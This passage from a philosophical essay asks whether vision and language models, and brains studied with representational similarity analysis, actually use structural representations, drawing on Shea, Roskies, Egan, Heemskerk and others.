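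In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. They then moved a city's activations closer to or further from values that matched its true location. Moving them further away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only a little. This is better evidence of use than a correlation would be. But the experiment altered only the correspondence with geography, so it can't rule out that the models relied more on patterns in how people write about cities.

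Williams also questions how Chen and colleagues measured success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about what people were likely to write. Following Shea, Williams argues that training determines which of these counts as success. The two models had learned only to predict text, so on this view they should have been tested on whether their answers were probable rather than true. If people also train a model by rating its answers for honesty, it can acquire the task of getting the facts right.

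Williams concludes that a model trained only on text could in principle exploit correspondences with the world, but that nobody has yet shown that one does. Two parts of his argument also apply to vision.

His method for comparing rival correspondences applies almost unchanged to vision models, where the rivals might be similarities in shape, texture or background. Bracci and colleagues' classifiers linked animals with their habitats. Researchers could take two copies of such a network, make the similarity structure correspond more closely to kinds of animal in one and to habitats in the other, and test which copy labels new photographs better.

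His point about training could help settle what a vision model's states represent when several subject matters share a structure, as pixel colour, skin colour and ripeness may in photographs of bananas. Suppose a network learned to sort such photographs using labels from people who had cut the bananas open to check their ripeness. Ripeness determined the labels, so a correspondence with ripeness would best explain the network's success. If someone painted a ripe banana green and the network called it unripe, it would be wrong. The photographs also connect the network causally with bananas, as Peacocke's account requires, while a model trained only on text lacks this connection.

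The same reasoning makes it harder to infer shared content from a model's match with people. Training rewards an ordinary classifier for correct labels, not for arranging images as people do, so matching people doesn't itself count as a success for it. On Shea's view, a person and a model share content only if each exploits a correspondence with the same part of the world. An RSA score that compares them only with each other can't establish this.

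### What does RSA observe?

In *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, Roskies (2021) gives a qualified defence of RSA as evidence of representation in the brain. She calls voxel activity a "proxy" for the real vehicles of representation. A voxel can contain millions of neurons, and their average activity doesn't cause anything in the brain, but it suggests where to look for the neurons that do.

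Roskies calls the representations that RSA reveals "provisional", because RSA shows that information is present and how it is organised, but not that later processes use it. She considers this the method's biggest failing. Linking brain activity to behaviour can make it more likely that the information is used. In a 2014 study by Charest and colleagues, differences between people's brain responses to familiar objects predicted differences in how similar they judged the objects to be. Roskies accepts that this does not prove causation. Chong, Chen and colleagues found no such link in their eight participants.

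Roskies also argues that psychologists accept representations on evidence no better than RSA's. Shepard's experiments on imagined rotation, for example, relied on reaction times, which give no access to a representation's vehicle, while RSA at least points to a brain region. The comparison is fair about vehicles. But Shepard's group inferred a representation to explain behaviour, whereas many RSA studies, as she concedes, don't compare brain activity with behaviour.

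Much of this difficulty disappears in artificial networks, because researchers can record the activations that later layers receive and don't need a proxy. Roskies notes that causes are also relatively easy to test there. So the main obstacle to finding out whether a vision model uses its similarity structure is that few researchers have run the right experiments.

Some critics deny that anyone has observed a structural representation in the brain, whether in single neurons, in maps across the cortex or in the spaces that RSA describes. If a structural representation has to meet all of Gładziejewski's conditions, finding that two tables resemble each other does not amount to observing one. Mamak and Miłkowski attribute to the philosopher Facchin the related objection that the units researchers analyse, such as voxels, don't match those the brain works with. In response, they compare RSA to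 an instrument with limited resolution, which can detect a large structure without revealing its details.

They also propose that RSA detects a network of correspondences. Activity patterns correspond to the objects that people see, and the arrangement of those patterns corresponds to arrangements in other brains. The same activity can also correspond to several things, such as an object's shape in one processing stream and its motion in another. A system that compares information from different sources can detect some of its own errors when those sources conflict.

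Mamak and Miłkowski think this explains why brain activity clusters by meaningful categories, such as animate and inanimate things, in both people and monkeys. They suggest the clustering would be a strange coincidence if content had no effects in the brain. But such clusters have other explanations. Training networks on labels produces them, and Dujmović and colleagues reproduced much of the human brain's similarity structure with single pixels in well-chosen places.

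Mamak and Miłkowski themselves call RSA an incomplete account of representation because it doesn't show whether later mechanisms use the structure to detect errors. Roskies agrees, and the critics have a good case against treating a high RSA score as an observation of content. Their case doesn't show that the brain lacks structural representations, because RSA doesn't test whether the brain uses the structure it measures.

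### Could a system use structure without representing anything?

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that similarity structure can help explain behaviour, but deny that it therefore has content. The height of the tide, for example, corresponds to the position of the moon. People can use the tide to make true or false claims about the moon, but the tide itself is neither true nor false.

The tides example is a good objection to the view that resemblance is enough for content. It is less effective against Shea, because tides don't use their correspondence with the moon for anything. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto argue that adding use and sensitivity to error still isn't enough, and describe a machine that tries a set of keys in a lock. When a key won't turn, the resistance makes the machine try the next one, so the machine responds to the mismatch without representing it.

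The example shows that correcting failures is not sufficient for content. But the machine doesn't exploit a structural correspondence either, since it would work equally well however the keys were related to one another. A better test would be a machine that measured the lock, compared the measurements with a table of key shapes and chose the closest match. If it chose the wrong key because its measurements were inaccurate, we would naturally say that it had misrepresented the lock.

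Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could still describe this as a misalignment between the machine and the lock that is neither true nor false. They doubt that a history of success can supply determinate content, since it doesn't settle whether the frog represents a black dot, a fly or food. Shea has a partial answer, because being a black dot is not what made the frog's behaviour persist. Flies and food are harder to separate, because nearly every fly a frog has eaten was also food.

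Frances Egan, whose account of adding machines illustrated the difference between vehicle and content, raises a different doubt. As Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, explains, she divides a scientific account of the mind into a "theory proper" and a "gloss". The theory proper specifies:

- the mathematical function that a system computes;
- the algorithms, structures and processes by which it does so;
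- how its internal states vary with things in its normal environment.

Egan thinks this is enough to explain what the system can do, and that content belongs to the gloss, which helps readers see how the theory bears on the abilities they wanted to understand. Suppose some neurons respond to faces, but also to face-like shapes and to two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, a researcher who says the neurons represent faces has chosen the most helpful description, not discovered an additional fact.

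Egan argues that content could be part of the theory proper only if it met two conditions. First, scientists would have to distinguish a system's states partly by their content, so that a change in content would be a change in the system itself. Second, the content would have to be determined by a natural relation between the state and the world rather than by convenience. She thinks neither condition holds, because a system can keep computing the same function while the content that scientists ascribe to it changes.

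Heemskerk accepts both conditions but argues that some research meets them. He counts a change in content as a change in the system if it affects what the system does or how it does it. His main example is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition. He argues that Chang and Tsao distinguish neural states by their content, and that what the system itself can encode and decode, rather than researchers' convenience, determines that content.

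If Heemskerk is right about this study, Egan's claim is too general. But one successful example does not show that content plays the same role in research on vision models. Researchers who name a network's dimension "animal" when "furry" would fit equally well are doing roughly what Egan describes, since neither name changes the computation.

Intervention tests can support a stronger claim. If they showed that a network's accuracy depended on how well its states corresponded to kinds of animal, and not on how well they corresponded to fur, "animal" would be a better description, and not just a more convenient one. Egan could accept this result and still regard the word "represents" as a gloss on it, since the result concerns the computation and its relation to the environment.
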